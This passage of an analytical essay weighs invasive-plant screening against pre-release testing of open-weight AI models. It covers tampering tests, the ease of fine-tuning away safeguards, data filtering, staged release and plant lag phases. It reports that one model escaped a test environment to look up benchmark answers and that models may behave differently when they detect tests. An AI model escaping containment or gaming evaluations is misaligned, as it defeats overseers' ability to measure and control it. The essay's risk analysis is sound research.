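The Australian result applies only partly to AI models. Screening paid off there partly because one more shrub adds little to the plant trade. One more mid-sized language model also adds little, but a model that can do things no other open-weight model can has no substitute, so wrongly blocking it would deprive users of much more.

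If open release is blocked, the developer can still sell access to the model or give the weights to approved researchers. The loss from blocking is therefore the benefit of open release minus the benefit of the best alternative. That loss is small for someone who only wants a chatbot, but total for a researcher who needs to examine the weights and cannot get approval.

Marginal risk also has a weakness when developers judge one release at a time. Each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of releases that each look acceptable can greatly raise the total risk. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend.

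### The missing base rate

No one has measured the base rate of harmful releases of model weights. Biologists can count the plants people introduced and the ones that became weeds, though they disagree about what counts as a weed. A similar count for models would require an agreed definition of a harmful release, a way to trace misuse to a particular set of weights, and an estimate of what the same people would have done without those weights.

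The answer also depends on what counts as a release. The harmful share is probably tiny if every small derivative on Hugging Face counts. It could be much higher if only the most capable models count, but there are few of them and each differs from the last. The loss needed to justify rejection differs by a factor of about 100 between the first and last rows of the table, and nobody can say with confidence which row is closer for models. Developers also don't know the values of s and f for models, since the 90 and 30 percent figures come from plants.

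We don't need to know the base rate separately, though, because the decision depends on the base rate multiplied by the loss per harmful release, which is the expected harm of a release chosen at random. The Australian check used this approach when it compared total damage with total sales. An estimate of total expected harm would be enough for models too, if a good one existed.

### Openness and restriction

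The case for openness is that people can do some useful things only with the weights. Researchers who study a model's internal workings need its parameters, not just its text output. With the weights, outsiders can check a developer's claims and attack the model with the tools a criminal would use. Organisations with sensitive records can run the model on their own machines, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect can adapt it themselves. Security teams can use it to find flaws in their own systems without depending on a few suppliers. Tse and colleagues add that open weights spread influence over AI beyond a handful of companies and countries.

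If dangerous releases are rare, a strict screen would block many harmless models and lose these benefits each time. These losses would also be easy to overlook. When a harmful release gets through, there are victims and newspaper reports, but nobody notices the research that never happened because a developer withheld a harmless model. Officials who are blamed only for letting harmful models through will tend to reject too many.

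The case for restriction is that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. One skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the result for people who couldn't have done so themselves. The developer therefore has to judge the worst version anyone could make from the weights, and Tse and colleagues recommend treating an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one.

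A developer can reverse a decision to withhold a model but not a decision to publish it, so waiting is valuable when the developer might learn more, especially if better evidence should arrive soon. This argument weakens if no such evidence is coming, because a delay can then go on indefinitely without anyone learning more.

### When one loss outweighs the rest

So far L has been an average, as if every invader did the same damage. An average can mislead when a few losses are enormous. Suppose 10 of 1,000 releases do harm, nine of them costing $10 million each and the tenth $100 billion. A screen that caught the nine and missed the tenth would have a catch rate of 90 percent but prevent less than a thousandth of the damage. Plant screens give some reason to worry about this, because major and minor weeds had similar scores for consequences in the Hawaiian reanalysis.

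A clean record is also poor evidence about very rare losses. A one-in-1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster gives an expected loss of $100 million per release, and a one-in-10,000 chance gives $10 million. The higher risk might justify blocking a release when the lower one would not, but telling them apart would take a record of thousands of comparable releases.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a 2025 forum post, estimates that releasing open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. That is an average over many possible futures, most of which have no pandemic caused by such weapons. The author notes that COVID killed around 30 million people and guesses that the models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points.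 An increase of exactly 0.1 points gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.3 points or pandemics deadlier than COVID. The author calls the estimate quite uncertain, and it depends heavily on how many competent people would want to attempt such an attack.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, 100,000 deaths amount to a loss of $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The author doubts that releasing models openly, rather than offering them through a closed service, brings ordinary benefits that large. But the author does not recommend campaigning against such releases, because he or she worries more about people losing control of much more powerful AI systems. The author expects open weights to reduce that danger by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do, and considers the danger so large that even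 a small reduction outweighs the deaths.

In this account, both the harms and the benefits depend on rare catastrophes, and there is little data for estimating either. One commenter replied that safety researchers had hardly used the largest open-weight models and mostly worked with small ones, which would make the benefit smaller. Another said that terrorists already have many cheap ways to do great damage and rarely use them, which would reduce the expected harm. The author conceded some uncertainty on both points. The post's conclusion also has a limit, because the author thought open release would probably become harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research or copy and sustain themselves without human help.

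The plant table suggests why people disagree so sharply about tests before release. People who put the possible loss high enough will want every capable model withheld, even if it passes, while people who think catastrophe is practically impossible will want every model published, even if it fails. A test can change decisions only for people between these positions, and a more accurate test is useful across a wider range of views.

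### Barred until assessed, or allowed until shown harmful

Governments also have to decide how to treat species that nobody has assessed. Australia keeps unassessed plants out. Lodge complained to O'Donnell that officials in the United States prohibited most species only after people had introduced them. Lodge and colleagues report that the US Department of Agriculture has since adopted a middle course, barring plants that look risky until it has fully assessed them.

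The default rule determines who bears the burden of missing evidence. If everything stays out until somebody assesses it, importers face delays and have a reason to supply the facts. If everything is allowed until someone proves harm, the public bears the risk, and importers have little reason to look for evidence of harm. Allowing entry by default suits candidates that are rarely harmful and easy to withdraw. Requiring assessment first makes more sense where a mistake would be serious and permanent, which is why most wealthy countries require trials before a new drug goes on sale. Requiring assessment also costs more to run, and a large company can afford a long assessment more easily than a university group can.

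In the United States, Senator Adam Schiff's proposed MONITOR Act would move toward the first rule by requiring approval before advanced AI models are released. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) lists it among three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. An approval requirement would face the base-rate problem. If the tests were no better than the weed questionnaire and 1 percent of models were dangerous, regulators would block about 33 harmless releases for each dangerous one.

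Limiting the requirement to advanced models could greatly reduce false positives. Suppose 10 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and 9 of those are among the 100 most capable. A regulator that screened only those 100, with the same accuracy as before, would catch about 8 dangerous models and wrongly block about 27 harmless ones. That is a little over 3 false positives for each dangerous model caught, but the regulator would miss about 2 dangerous models instead of 1. The improvement depends entirely on dangerous models being concentrated among the most capable. Tse and colleagues make a similar assumption when they recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and only light checks for those well behind.

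Their framework would also replace a yes-or-no decision with three possible outcomes: full release, restricted or staged release, and suspension. Z.AI used the middle option for its model GLM-5.3. It first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access through a controlled service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A false positive does less harm under this arrangement because the model is still available in some form while the developer gathers evidence.

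A national rule controls models less effectively than plants, because weights cross borders easily. If a foreign developer publishes an equally capable model, blocking the domestic one prevents little harm. Users also lose little, since they can download the foreign model, and most of the loss falls on the blocked developer.

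## Tests of open-weight models before release

Before releasing a model, a developer can give it a dangerous task and see whether it succeeds, which a border official assessing a species by questionnaire can't do.

### What a developer can test

The simplest tests measure dangerous capabilities. Testers might ask a model to break into a simulated company network, or to answer questions that someone trying to make a weapon would get stuck on, and count how often it succeeds. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, so refusals can make these tests underestimate what the model can do.

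Other tests measure how easily people can undo a model's safeguards, and the results are poor. Developers of protective training methods often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other teams attacked these methods, the best held for only several hundred training steps, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A step can use several examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks. "Unlearning", which tries to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge, has done no better. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite research in the *International AI Safety Report* in which fewer than 100 examples reversed it.

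A developer should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards, and ask what that person could then do with the model. A tampering test is meant to answer that question. Testers train the model further on material chosen to make it more harmful, as an attacker might, then measure its dangerous capabilities again.

Tse and colleagues say that ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst a hostile user could get from the weights, while tampering tests give a tighter upper bound. "Upper bound" seems too strong, because a tampering test shows only what one team managed, and a team with more money, data or skill might manage more. Casper and colleagues add that the results depend heavily on the training settings, and that no existing toolkit covers every way of altering a model. Most research deals with hostile fine-tuning, but merging or compressing a model can also weaken its safeguards.

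Testers also need to give the model the tools and documents an attacker would give it. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, a model that lacked knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answers.

### Two published tests

OpenAI ran a tampering test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. It had already delayed the release, citing safety concerns, as Özcan and colleagues report. Its researchers trained the model further for biological and cyber misuse, then compared the altered versions with other open and closed models to estimate how much risk a release would add. OpenAI then released the model, so it evidently found the added risk acceptable. In early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests before release.

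Later open-weight models are better than gpt-oss, at least at hacking. This makes gpt-oss itself less worrying, since a criminal can now download a better model. But OpenAI's test no longer indicates the most that a hostile user could get from open weights. Each new leading model needs its own test, and most developers seem not to have published one.

The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly ran a different kind of test on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They measured what the model could do as Moonshot served it, without further training (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

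One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how many steps a model completes towards a full attack on each. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking a month earlier. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious step, arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can make the target run any program. The strongest closed models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

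The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines, with a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network was easier to attack than a real one because it had a planted route in and nobody defending it. The institutes also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these tasks, so an attacker would have had little need to remove them.

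These results were soon out of date too. In December 2026 Britain's AISI tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Its report, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic had released in June.

### Removing dangerous material from training data

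Because people can remove safeguards so easily, a developer may do better to keep dangerous material out of the training data. On present evidence, this filtering works best for a whole field of science and less well for narrow scientific topics or simple tendencies such as toxic language. Casper and colleagues report that models trained without material on biological threats can resist thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. One biology filter used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

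Running thousands of training steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The protection could then depend on how hard it is to find suitable training material, and Casper and colleagues say nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is. Results also vary with how the developer builds the filter. OpenAI's researchers found that a filter they applied to gpt-oss was ineffective.

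Hacking is a particularly hard case because a model that writes good software has already learned much of what it needs to attack software. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an unusually clear example. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows a model's initial training on very large amounts of data.

According to Maier (2026), Moonshot noticed in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws with more of this training. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general data and security tasks among its practice exercises. It removed both for the open release and kept the general coding tasks.

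Moonshot then compared models with and without the cuts, using its own test based on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent, and the released version solved 81 percent.

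The new training would therefore have added about 57 percentage points, and the cuts removed 9.5 of them, or a sixth. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but a model that solves four in five of these tasks is still good at hacking.

The cuts may matter more for marginal risk. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test. K3.1 Pro scored slightly lower with the cuts but would have scored higher without them. Judged by this test alone, a criminal who already had the DeepSeek model would gain nothing by switching to K3.1 Pro. Results on the British institute's simulated networks suggest that switching could help, since no earlier open-weight model had matched Claude Mythos 5 there. Attacking a whole network takes long chains of actions, and a model can be good at that without being the best at exploiting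 single flaws. A developer who checks marginal risk on only one test could easily miss a new ability.

Moonshot also filtered the training data late. K3.1 Pro started from Kimi K3, so it probably retained anything about hacking that K3 had learned in earlier training. The evidence that filtering has lasting effects comes mainly from models that never saw the filtered material. Someone with similar data and enough computing power might bring K3.1 Pro's score back to about 90 percent or higher. A tampering test would have measured this by training the released model on exploit tasks and scoring it again.

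Scores from different tests are also hard to compare. Kimi K3 scored about a third on both Moonshot's test and ExploitBench, but Moonshot counted only arbitrary code execution, while ExploitBench also gave credit for earlier steps, which accounted for Kimi K3's entire score there. A rule such as "withhold any model that scores over 50 percent on hacking" would need to specify the test.

### Where to set the threshold

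The framework that Tse and colleagues wrote for Concordia AI and Z.AI takes its basic limits from a companion document on AI in general. "Red lines" are outcomes that nobody should accept, such as certain kinds of cyber or biological harm. "Yellow lines" are early warnings that call for stronger precautions. Tse and colleagues give four considerations for deciding how much extra margin an open release needs. The last column of the table below applies each one to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

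| Consideration | Meaning | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Where people run the model, and under what controls | Anywhere, with whatever filters the user chooses to keep |
| Threat source | Who or what could set off the harm | Anyone who can run a very large model, or use a copy that someone else runs |
| Enabling capability | What the model can do without safeguards and after further training | At least 81 percent on Moonshot's exploit test |
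| Societal resilience | How well society withstands and recovers from harm | Depends partly on how fast people fix flaws; defenders can use the model too |

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb, so none of the four has its own pass mark. The same model could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable two years later, if software companies had by then fixed the kinds of flaws it exploits.

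The case for more cautious triggers rests on the first two considerations. The controls on a closed service reduce some of the risk from a capable model. Publishing the weights removes those controls and gives everyone access at once, from ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools to organisations with resources like the developer's. A level of ability that is acceptable in a controlled service may therefore be too risky in a model anyone can download.

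Tse and colleagues mention several of the points on the other side. Customers of closed services can also sometimes override the safeguards, using the fine-tuning that a company sells. The largest open-weight models need so much hardware and expertise that few people can modify them. The download page for the weights of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro lists 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Outsiders who study an open model may find and fix enough problems to justify a higher threshold later.

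The argument still holds despite these points, but a developer applying it could count the same danger twice. If testers have measured what the model can do after hostile training, the score already includes that danger, and lowering the threshold to allow for hostile training would count it again. The loss of monitoring and the wider range of users would still justify some extra caution.

The framework's main weakness is how much it leaves to judgement. The weed questionnaire has cut-off scores, so anyone can check whether officials applied them. But two careful assessors could weigh the four considerations for K3.1 Pro, reach opposite verdicts and both say they had followed the framework. Z.AI also has an interest in which models are judged acceptable to release, because it publishes open-weight models itself.

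Moonshot used a simpler rule. As Maier summarises it, the company did not want open weights to extend what any model can do in hacking, and it said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This is consistent with the British institute's result, since the closed model that K3.1 Pro matched was more than four months old. The rule is easy to apply, but it would let open-weight developers publish something similar to the latest closed models a few months later, however dangerous those models become. It also ignores differences in controls. Somebody using K3.1 Pro at home to attack a company does not have to get past safeguards like those Anthropic puts on Claude Mythos 5.

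Tse and colleagues also recommend testing again whenever a developer makes a material change to a model's training data, later training, tools or method of release. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, started from the same base as Kimi K3 but scored more than twice as high on Moonshot's test only three months later, so anyone relying on K3's results would have badly misjudged it.

### Releasing a model in stages

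Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access that are more open for models with stronger evidence of safety. Most models would stay fully open. For a very capable model with clear scientific uses, the developer would let researchers download the weights only after checking their identity and credentials, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank vet their users. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that doesn't give them the weights. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

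This closely resembles the green, yellow and red zones of Tse and colleagues, whose yellow zone also includes vetted access. The main difference is that Özcan and colleagues want credible evidence that a developer can manage the risks before it opens a model, so missing evidence counts against release. Tse and colleagues start with the benefits of openness and ask how much risk a release would add to what people can already do. Their approach would much more readily allow the release of a model that resembles others already in circulation.

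Vetted downloads are the weakest part of the proposal because a single leak or theft would make the model public for good. A sandbox is safer because the weights stay on the developer's machines, but it costs money to run and may not suit researchers who need to alter the model freely. Tiers also do little if a competitor ignores them. Özcan and colleagues give an example from 2025, when Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as a possible weapons risk, while DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks did not measure weapons risk, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that one company's caution can achieve little alone.

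Moonshot also released Kimi K3.1 Pro in stages, though quickly. It made the model available through its apps and a paid service on 23 October 2026, then released the weights 12 days later, on 4 November.

Twelve days is enough for outside experts to run some capability tests. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's launch and four days before the planned release of its weights. They had to be selective about what they tested, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on a single benchmark. The British institute published its results for K3.1 Pro on 8 December, more than a month after the weights were released, which was too late for even a very alarming result to change the decision.

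Such a short period reveals much less about misuse. Suppose criminals start using a model on launch day, and each undiscovered case has the same chance of coming to light every day. If half the cases are discovered within 60 days, only about 13 percent would be known after 12 days. If discovering half took a year, only about 2 percent would be. Odd behaviour can also take time to appear. Kimi K3 drew scrutiny in August, after it escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Its weights had been due for publication on 27 July.

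A controlled service also gives people little chance to change the model, though that ability is what makes open weights distinctive. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer can offer fine-tuning as part of the service and watch what customers train the model to do. The developer would want few restrictions on the training data, so that it could see realistic misuse while it can still withdraw access. The experiment is somewhat uncomfortable, and careful criminals would probably wait until the weights were released.

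They also describe technical options between open and closed release. A developer could keep some of the model's layers on its own servers, so that nobody could run the full model without the developer. But this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. The developer could also release the model in encrypted form, but current methods only work for models with tens of millions of parameters, and K3.1 Pro is tens of thousands of times larger.

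The length of the trial stage probably matters less than whether a set date or the test results end it. Moonshot announced the deadline for the weights on the day it launched the service, so testers had to finish by then. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 only after it had finished its safety evaluations. A trial is mostly a product launch if no result could change the release plan, so a developer that wants to learn from one should decide in advance what result would make it delay. It should also give outside testers access to the weights so that they can try tampering too. This takes longer, and competitors may publish first.

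### Checking the tests against later harm

Tests of models measure an ability directly, so they can provide evidence even about a model unlike any before it. The weed questionnaire instead predicts from a plant's traits and past record, but biologists have checked its predictions against known outcomes.

Few developers or researchers have checked whether models with worrying test results cause more harm after release. A high hacking score shows that a model can exploit certain flaws under certain conditions. Actual harm also depends on whether criminals choose that model, whether they could have done the same without it, and how well their targets defend themselves. A low score can understate a model's abilities if testers missed a way of drawing one out or the model behaved differently because it detected the test.

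A proper check would start with a list of releases chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. It should include unremarkable models as well as famous ones, since Lonsdale's objection to testing weed screens on notorious weeds and obviously harmless plants would apply here too. For each model, researchers would need:

- scores from the same set of tests, before and after tampering, recorded on the day of release
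- the number of people who used the model and its derivatives, and for how long
- incidents that investigators had traced to that model, judged by people who did not know its scores
- an estimate of what the same offenders could have done with other tools

The third item is probably the hardest. Researchers can sometimes work out which model a derivative came from by examining its weights, but an investigator usually sees only the damage. Tse and colleagues suggest using indirect evidence, such as the kinds of abuse that companies detect on comparable closed services. This evidence would help identify common types of misuse but would rarely show which open-weight model a particular criminal had used.

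The small number of models would also make it hard to measure how well the tests work. Suppose 5 of 100 leading models later caused serious harm, and the tests had flagged all five. Tests that catch only 55 percent of harmful models would still flag all five about one time in twenty. Biologists have had hundreds of plants to work with, but there may never be that many leading open-weight models at any one level of ability.

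Nobody learns whether a rejected plant or a withheld model would have done harm, but researchers may be able to make a better guess about the model. If one company withholds a model and another publishes an equally capable one six months later, the effects of the second give some idea of what the first would have done. Such comparisons could provide the first rough estimate of how often developers withhold models that would have been harmless.

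Researchers could run a more modest check without data on crime. A tampering test is partly a prediction of how capable a hostile user could make the model. Researchers could record that prediction at release and, a year later, run the same tests on the strongest derivatives they can find. If those derivatives regularly scored above the prediction, developers would know that their worst-case tests were too mild and roughly how much margin to add.

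## Records of lag phases in plants and animals

AI models have too short a history to show how long trouble normally takes to appear, but biologists can find this out for introduced plants and animals from planting lists, animal counts and herbaria, which are collections of dried plants labelled with the place and date of picking. Some of these records go back centuries. The recorded delays range from two years to more than three hundred, partly because species differ and partly because researchers have measured different intervals.

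### Slow starts at a constant rate

A population that grows at a constant rate looks dormant at first. Suppose ten plants escape from a garden and their number doubles every three years. After 30 years, or ten doublings, there are roughly 10,000 plants, which people could easily overlook if they were scattered over a large region. After 60 years there are roughly 10 million. On an ordinary graph, this growth looks like a long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise.

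An inherent lag is the slow-looking start of ordinary exponential growth, while a prolonged lag is a delay longer than such growth would produce. Kelly, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2021) complain in *Population growth lags in introduced species* that most studies have not tested which kind of lag occurred. The difference matters for forecasting invasions. During an inherent lag, a botanist who started with ten plants and counted the population every three years would find 20, 40 and then 80, and could predict further growth. During a prolonged lag, counts at the same intervals might give no warning of later growth.

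Sahara mustard in the American Southwest seems to be a case of an inherent lag. A collector first found it near Palm Springs, California, in 1927, and some botanists later thought it had not spread for decades before expanding rapidly in the 1980s. Winkler, Chapin and colleagues (2019), in *Multiple introductions and population structure during the rapid expansion*, gathered 2,915 dated records and counted how many squares of about one square kilometre the plant had reached by each year up to 2016. The counts closely followed a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which indicates constant proportional growth.

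If the plant spread from one square to at most 2,915 in 89 years, its range doubled about every eight years. At that pace it would have reached only about 100 squares by 1980 and more than a thousand others by 2016, which would have looked like a boom to people living there. The evidence is a little weaker than the neat line makes it look, because the counts are running totals and botanists searched roadsides intensively in 2004 and 2005.

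*Short Lag Times for Invasive Tropical Plants* (Daehler 2009) describes a similar result from an experiment in which Memmott and colleagues released groups of insects of different sizes and tracked their growth and spread. The small groups took longer to reach any given size, but they all grew exponentially, so there was no delay beyond the one caused by starting small.

### Lags in herbarium records

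To find a prolonged lag, researchers have to look for a change in the growth rate itself. *Invading plants remain undetected in a lag phase*, a 2024 study by Robeck, Essl and colleagues, did this for 5,711 time series of herbarium records, each covering one naturalised plant species in one region. The nine regions were Australia, New Zealand's North and South Islands, Madagascar, South Africa, Japan, Great Britain, Ireland and the United States. The researchers found a lag in 35 percent of the series, and these lags lasted about 40 years on average. The longest was 320 years, for the sycamore maple in Britain, where botanists first recorded it in 1613.

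Many earlier studies plotted the running total of specimens against time, which makes lags look more common than they are. Even when a population grows steadily, its running total starts flat and turns steep, and some researchers mistook the flat part for a lag phase. Running totals also break the usual statistical tests' assumption that data points are independent, because each year's total includes the specimens from all earlier years.

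Changes in collecting effort can make records show a lag that never happened. Suppose collectors pick 100 specimens of introduced plants in 1900 and 1,000 in 1980, and one species makes up 1 percent of the specimens in both years. Its yearly records rise from 1 to 10, although it has become no more common relative to the other introduced plants.

Robeck and colleagues therefore modelled the number of specimens collected each year instead of the running total. They also included the total number of introduced plants collected each year, so that an increase in collecting would not be mistaken for the spread of a species. Then they fitted a line on a logarithmic scale and let it bend wherever a bend improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Growth at a constant rate gives a straight line on this scale, even if it seems to start slowly on an ordinary graph, so a bend suggests that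 the rate changed.

A plant counted as having a lag if its line had at least one bend and rose after the first one. Read literally, this rule would also include a plant that spread fast and then more slowly, so some of the 35 percent may not be lags in the usual sense.

Their choice of plants could bias the figure the other way. They dropped any series with fewer than 15 records, and this and other checks removed more than half of the original 12,538 series. A plant still in a long lag is likely to have few records, so it was more likely to be dropped. They also couldn't detect a lag longer than the period the records cover, so they could not have found a 320-year lag in Australia, where the oldest record in the data dates from 1770.

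An older study shows how much the method matters. Larkin (2011), in *Lengths and correlates of lag phases in upper-Midwest plant invasions*, found lags in 77 percent of 257 sets of records from Wisconsin and the area around Chicago, with an average length of 47 years. He corrected for collecting effort, but he fitted his models to running totals. He also compared his two-phase model, a straight line followed by a curve, only with a single straight line. The two-phase model would fit steady exponential growth better than a straight line would, so such growth could have been mistaken for a lag. Part of the difference from newer findings may also be real, since he studied only plants that experts considered invasive or likely to become so.

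Robeck and colleagues looked at 1,292 species that had naturalised in more than one of their study regions, to see whether a species that lagged in one region also lagged in others. About 12 percent lagged in every region where they had naturalised, 30 percent lagged in none, and 58 percent lagged in only some. They concluded that for most species a lag depends more on the region than on the plant.

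Chance alone would give a similar split. If every introduction of every species had a 35 percent chance of a lag, then 12 percent of species found in two regions would lag in both, 42 percent in neither and 46 percent in only one. Of species found in three regions, 68 percent would lag in some but not all. Whether a plant lagged in one country therefore seems to be a poor guide to whether it will lag in another, even though its record as a weed is one of the best predictors border officials have.

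### Planting records from Hawai'i

"Lag" can mean the delay between a species' introduction and when it first spreads by itself, or the delay between that first spread and the start of rapid growth. Herbarium studies mostly capture the second delay, because many of their records begin when a plant is already growing wild.

The best-known estimates of the first delay come from Kowarik's 1995 study of woody plants introduced to Europe. According to Daehler's summary, trees took an average of 170 years from introduction to first escape from cultivation, and shrubs took an average of 131 years. Kowarik calculated these figures by comparing the date a plant appeared on historical planting lists with the date it appeared in a flora, a book that catalogues the wild plants of an area.

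Daehler's data came closer to direct observation. In 1919 the botanist Harold Lyon began planting hundreds of foreign species in the Manoa Valley near Honolulu, to find trees that could restore damaged forest. He usually planted 6 to 30 of each, cleared the weeds around them at first, and then mostly left them alone. From 1921 to 1950 he and his grounds manager reported every year which species were escaping. The site later became an arboretum, whose staff continued to record escapes.

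Of the species planted there, 23 became invasive pests. The 21 woody ones took an average of 14 years to start spreading. The herbs took 5 years, but there were only two of them. No pest took more than 22 years, although the records were long enough to show lags of up to 89 years.

Several differences may explain why these delays are so much shorter than Kowarik's. Plants in Hawai'i can grow all year, whereas many of the slow species in Europe came from warmer places and may not have been able to spread until the climate warmed. Lyon planted next to natural vegetation, so seeds did not have far to travel, while a tree in a city garden may have nowhere suitable to spread. Lyon also looked for escapes every year. Decades can pass between editions of a flora, so a plant that escapes just after one edition is published is not recorded until the next.

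The Hawaiian figures have weaknesses too. Twenty of the 23 first escapes date from 1932 to 1943, which suggests that Lyon recorded them in bursts. Frequent reporting stopped in 1950, so a plant that took until the 1960s to escape was less likely to be dated precisely. Daehler says that all the pests began spreading within a few years of maturity, but strawberry guava can reproduce at three or four years old and Lyon did not record it escaping until year 18. The study also includes only species that had become pests by 2009, so it leaves out any that were still in a lag phase.

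*Time since Introduction, Seed Mass, and Genome Size Predict Successful Invaders* (Schmidt and Drake, 2011), a second Hawaiian study, found much longer delays. It used a checklist of 7,866 ornamental species grown in Hawai'i and, where the checklist gave a date of first collection, compared that date with whether the species had naturalised. The chance of naturalising rose with time since introduction along an S-shaped curve, with a midpoint at about 65 to 80 years. Of the 815 species introduced more than 80 years earlier, 31 percent had naturalised and 11 percent were weeds. Among more recent arrivals, the figures were 4.4 percent and 1.5 percent.

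The two Hawaiian results may be compatible, because Schmidt and Drake counted every naturalised plant while Daehler counted only pests. Time since introduction was a weaker predictor for the worst weeds than for naturalised plants in general, which Schmidt and Drake took as indirect evidence that serious pests start spreading sooner. Gardeners may also have planted the early arrivals more widely, which would have given those species more chances to escape regardless of how long they had been in Hawaii.

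| Study | Plants | What the researchers timed | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kowarik | Trees and shrubs in Europe | Planting list to published flora | 170 years (trees), 131 years (shrubs) |
| Schmidt and Drake | Ornamental plants in Hawai'i | First collection to naturalisation, judged from the share naturalised at each age | 65 to 80 years |
| Daehler | 23 pests in one Hawaiian valley | Planting to first recorded escape | 14 years (woody), 5 years (herbs) |
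| Larkin | Invasive or suspect plants in the upper Midwest | First record to faster growth in running totals | 47 years, where there was a lag |
| Robeck and colleagues | Naturalised plants in nine regions | First record to a bend in the yearly rate | About 40 years, where there was a lag |

Daehler reasoned that if most pests start to spread within a decade or two of planting, a government could test a doubtful species in a controlled field trial. He recommended such trials, in addition to screening before import, for valuable plants whose screening results were inconclusive, like those that the Australian questionnaire marks "evaluate further".

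An importer might still have to wait 20 years for the results of a trial on a woody plant. The trial would also work only if the plot had everything the plant needs to spread. A plant that lacked a pollinator, a fire or the right climate during the trial could pass it and become a pest later.

### Hoofed mammals

Researchers can test for prolonged lags more directly in animals, because people sometimes count them. Kelly and colleagues collected data on 36 introduced populations of deer, goats, camels and other hoofed mammals. They used each species' lifespan, age at maturity and number of young to work out how fast each population could have grown without limits. Then they compared this rate with the population's actual growth between the founding herd and a later count.

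Some herds grew about as fast as biology allows. On St Matthew Island in Alaska, reindeer increased from 29 to 6,000 in 19 years, doubling every 2.5 years, close to the theoretical minimum of 2.4. At the other extreme, sika deer in Poland increased only from 54 to 121 in 29 years, a doubling time of about 25 years. Of the 36 populations, 17 grew significantly more slowly than the theoretical rate, and Kelly and colleagues classed these as prolonged lags.

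The data are too limited to support that label. For 28 of the populations there were only two counts, the founding number and one later figure, so the result is an average over the whole period. A herd that grew quickly for 30 years and then ran out of food would look the same as one that stayed small for decades and then grew quickly.

This concern is serious because all 12 populations with more than 40 years between counts fell into the lagging group, while all 19 that did not lag had 30 years or less between counts. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that they could not detect crashes or changes in the growth rate, but add that the eight populations with more counts followed the theoretical curves fairly well. The study is good evidence that introduced mammal populations often grow below their maximum rate, but much weaker evidence that their growth is delayed.

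### What ends a lag

Biologists have proposed several explanations for prolonged lags, and more than one can apply to the same species.

A plant may not spread until a partner species arrives. Most fig species depend on their own species of wasp for pollination, so a fig tree planted where its wasp is absent can live for decades without producing a seedling. Several ornamental figs in Florida began to spread only after their wasps arrived. Daehler accepts that a missing partner can cause a long delay but thinks such cases are exceptions.

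Adaptation can also take time. People planted smooth cordgrass, a salt-marsh grass from the Atlantic coast, in San Francisco Bay in the early 1970s. According to Larkin, it was spreading aggressively two decades later, and the grass and its hybrids now do great damage around the bay. Winkler and colleagues mention a possible mechanism. A shortage of pollen limited the grass's seed production there, and plants that could fertilise themselves set more viable seed. Selection would have favoured those plants, and hybrids added genetic variation for it to act on. The timing fits this explanation, but the two decades of slow spread could also be an inherent lag.

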